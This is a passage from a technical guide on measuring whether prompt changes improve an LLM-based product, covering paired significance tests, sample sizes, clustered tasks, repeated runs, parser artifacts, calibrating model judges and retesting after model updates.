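In the first run of the code study by Rudyk and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 84 of 195 tasks with the zero-shot prompt and 88 with examples, or 43.1% and 45.1%. If each prompt had its own sample of 195 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.431 × 0.569 / 195 + 0.451 × 0.549 / 195) ≈ 0.050

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 10 points, so the true effect of the examples could be anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 12.

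Because both prompts ran on the same tasks, a more sensitive test is possible. Only tasks that one prompt solves and the other fails give a reason to prefer either prompt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests McNemar's test for such pass/fail results. If the prompts are equally good, each task whose outcome changed is as likely to be a gain as a loss.

The published totals don't show how many tasks changed, so suppose that examples gained 10 tasks and lost 6. These two counts are invented, but they match the net gain of four. The chance that 16 coin tosses split at least this unevenly is:

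p = 2 × [C(16, 10) + C(16, 11) + … + C(16, 16)] / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.45

Two equally good prompts would thus produce a gap this large nearly half the time. No other breakdown would make the result significant, since even the most favourable one, four tasks gained and none lost, gives p = 0.125. The study's later runs are also a reason for caution, since examples raised the count only from 83 to 85 in the second and from 81 to 82 in the third.

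With the invented counts, pairing cuts the margin of error from about 10 points to about 4. The plausible range then runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, so the examples may still help. If the team had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 3 points in return for tidier output, this result would support the change.

### How many tasks are enough?

The number of tasks needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and on the share of tasks whose outcome changes, d:

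n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning the test detects a real difference of size δ four times out of five. If 8% of tasks change outcome, as in the invented example, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 1,560 tasks. The exact McNemar test is slightly stricter, so roughly 1,600 is a safer target. If the two prompts were tested on separate samples of tasks, each would need about 9,700 tasks.

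Google's *Vertex AI Gemini* (2025), a guide for its cloud customers, recommends 200 to 500 examples "for stable results". The table shows the smallest difference, in percentage points, that a paired test of a given size can detect with 80% power.

| Tasks | 8% of outcomes change | 14% of outcomes change |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| 500 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 1,600 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The 14% comes from Cheng and colleagues, who tested Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,319 GSM8K problems. The model got 92 problems wrong only when the prompt had no examples, and 91 wrong only when it had eight. The prompt changed the outcome of 183 problems, or 14%, but the total number of correct answers differed by only one. Google's range is enough to detect large gains, but not to choose between prompts that differ by two points.

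Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. That calculation contains a mistake, and its stated assumptions give about 730.

All these numbers assume that the tasks are unrelated. In Qiu's tests, the score on 100 problems varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The standard approximation is:

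effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of tasks per source, and ρ measures how alike the results from one source are. It was about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic's templates and 0.037 for the code projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two hundred invoices from ten suppliers would give as much information as 13 unrelated invoices if ρ were 0.74, and 117 if it were 0.037. To compare prompts, a team would estimate ρ from the differences between the prompts' scores on each invoice, which may be less alike within a supplier than the scores themselves.

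### Repeated runs when temperature is fixed

A score depends partly on which tasks are in the test and partly on which answers the model happens to give. Repeated runs reduce only the variation in answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how large a difference between two typical models must be to count as significant on HumanEval's 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, the threshold is about 11 points. Pairing, which compares the models problem by problem, lowers it to 8 points, and averaging many answers per problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

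Most of the benefit of repeating tasks comes from the first few runs. In an example by Miller, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, two runs per task cut the variance of a score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The team should average the runs for each task before comparing prompts, because counting three runs of 195 tasks as 585 separate tasks would make the result look much more certain than it is.

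GPT-6.2 models have no temperature setting and cannot return token probabilities, which Miller recommended using to reduce noise when a model answers in a single token. Repeated runs are therefore the main way left to measure variation in these models and average it out.

Miller advised against lowering the temperature to reduce this variation. On a true/false question, a model that would be right 60% of the time becomes right every time, while one that would be right 40% of the time becomes wrong every time. The answers stop varying, but the score depends more on which questions are in the test. Averaging over runs also hides inconsistency, so the team should report the repeat-success rate as well.

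A team can measure noise by running the old prompt twice and comparing the results as if they came from two different prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check on two samples from the same model. If 7% of tasks change outcome between identical runs and 8% change after an edit, most of the changes after the edit reflect chance.

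### Perception, reasoning and rare inputs

Perception and reasoning tasks need separate scores because step-by-step reasoning can affect them in opposite ways. If the average changes reported earlier (+6.1 for mathematics with figures and −4.8 for counting) are percentage points, a test set split evenly between the two would show a gain of 0.7 points, while one with 80% counting would show a loss of 2.6. A team that saw only the overall average might adopt or reject the prompt because of the mix of tasks in its test set.

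Rare inputs may barely appear in a random sample. If one invoice in fifty is handwritten, 500 random invoices will include about ten. The team can add more handwritten invoices and report their score separately, but these should still count for only 2% of the overall score.

The usual formula for error bars works badly on such small groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula gives a margin of zero when a model gets every question right, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%, so a perfect score on 20 handwritten invoices is compatible with one error in every six or seven.

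### Gains that come from the parser

A prompt change can raise a model's score without improving its reading, because the score also depends on the parser, the software that picks the answer out of a reply. Suppose a zero-shot prompt and a few-shot prompt both lead a model to read the same 90 of 100 invoices correctly. With the zero-shot prompt, 12 of the correct replies end with a remark such as "The total is 121.00, including tax at 21%". A parser that takes the last number extracts 21, so the reply is marked wrong. With the few-shot prompt, every reply ends with the total, and the score rises from 78% to 90%.

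A paired test can't detect this error. With 12 tasks gained and none lost, it gives p ≈ 0.0005. Cheng and colleagues corrected a false gain of this kind in mathematics tests.

A team can correct for this by scoring the replies twice, once with the product's own parser and once by the answer each reply plainly gives. If the product does take the last number, customers would benefit from the 12-point gain. But a better parser or an enforced schema would achieve the same gain without lengthening the prompt with examples.

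Discarding unusable replies can also distort a comparison. Rudyk and colleagues excluded 23 of their 218 tasks because of such replies. This is defensible in a study of programming ability, but in a product each of those replies is a failure. A team should count them as wrong and report how often each prompt produces them.

### Calibrating a model judge

Teams also use model judges, like those that score web pages, to score answers to questions about images. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) found that these judges hardly use the image. Without it, GPT-4o's agreement with people on one benchmark fell only from 66.45% to 65.46%.

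The judges preferred detailed answers even when the details were wrong. One question asked for the name of a park that the picture didn't identify. A judge chose an answer with an invented name, even though the same model, when asked directly, said the picture didn't show it. GPT-4o agreed with people 59.0 points less often when the more detailed answer was the worse one, and the gap was still 44.6 points when the answers were equally long. Reasoning instructions tend to produce more detailed answers, so a judge like this could report an improvement when there was none. These judges are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

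Judges can also favour whichever answer comes first or last, or the output of their own model. To reduce these biases, a team can show each pair in both orders and use a judge from a different model family. The direction of a bias isn't always predictable. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Messing (2026) adds in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions cause errors that ordinary error bars leave out. Adding test cases narrows those bars without removing the error, so it helps to average over several judges and wordings.

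Calibration means having people label a sample of the outputs and measuring how often the judge is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use those error rates to correct the score:

corrected score = (r − f) / (h − f)

Here r is the share of all outputs that the judge accepts, h the share of good outputs it accepts, and f the share of bad outputs it accepts. In this invented example, the judge accepts bad answers more often when they come with detailed reasoning.

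| | Short answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 70% | 70% |
| Good answers accepted (h) | 90% | 90% |
| Bad answers accepted (f) | 20% | 40% |
| Judge's raw score (r) | 69% | 75% |
| Corrected with f = 30% for both | 65% | 75% |
| Corrected with separate error rates | 70% | 70% |

The raw scores show a false gain of 6 points, and correcting them with the same error rates for every prompt increases it to 10. Only calibrating each prompt separately removes the false gain.

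Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points ahead of Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw scores showed it 12.7 points behind. Applying a shared correction to both models widened the gap to 33 points, and correcting each model separately with the same formula gave a result too uncertain to use. A method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them correctly showed Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. When a judge is this poor, the team should weaken its claim or have people score more of the outputs.

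In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge accepts 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. Narrowing the corrected score to a range of less than 10 points takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited test cases. Comparing two prompts would take about twice as many labels.

### When the model changes

A test result applies to one prompt on one version of a model. Rudyk and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning helped Mistral 7B but not Mistral Large. OpenAI recommends keeping a product on a fixed model snapshot and building tests to rerun whenever the version changes. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it tells developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because the model already writes more concisely by default.

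When a new model version arrives, the team should rerun all four prompts, including the plain one. Testing only the current prompt would show whether the product still works, but not whether the examples are still worth including. If the judge is also due for an update, the team should have the new judge rescore the old outputs first. Otherwise, the team could mistake a more lenient judge for a better model.

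The final test set also needs replacing from time to time. It becomes more like a tuning set each time a team uses its results to choose a prompt, and suppliers may have changed their invoices since the team collected it.
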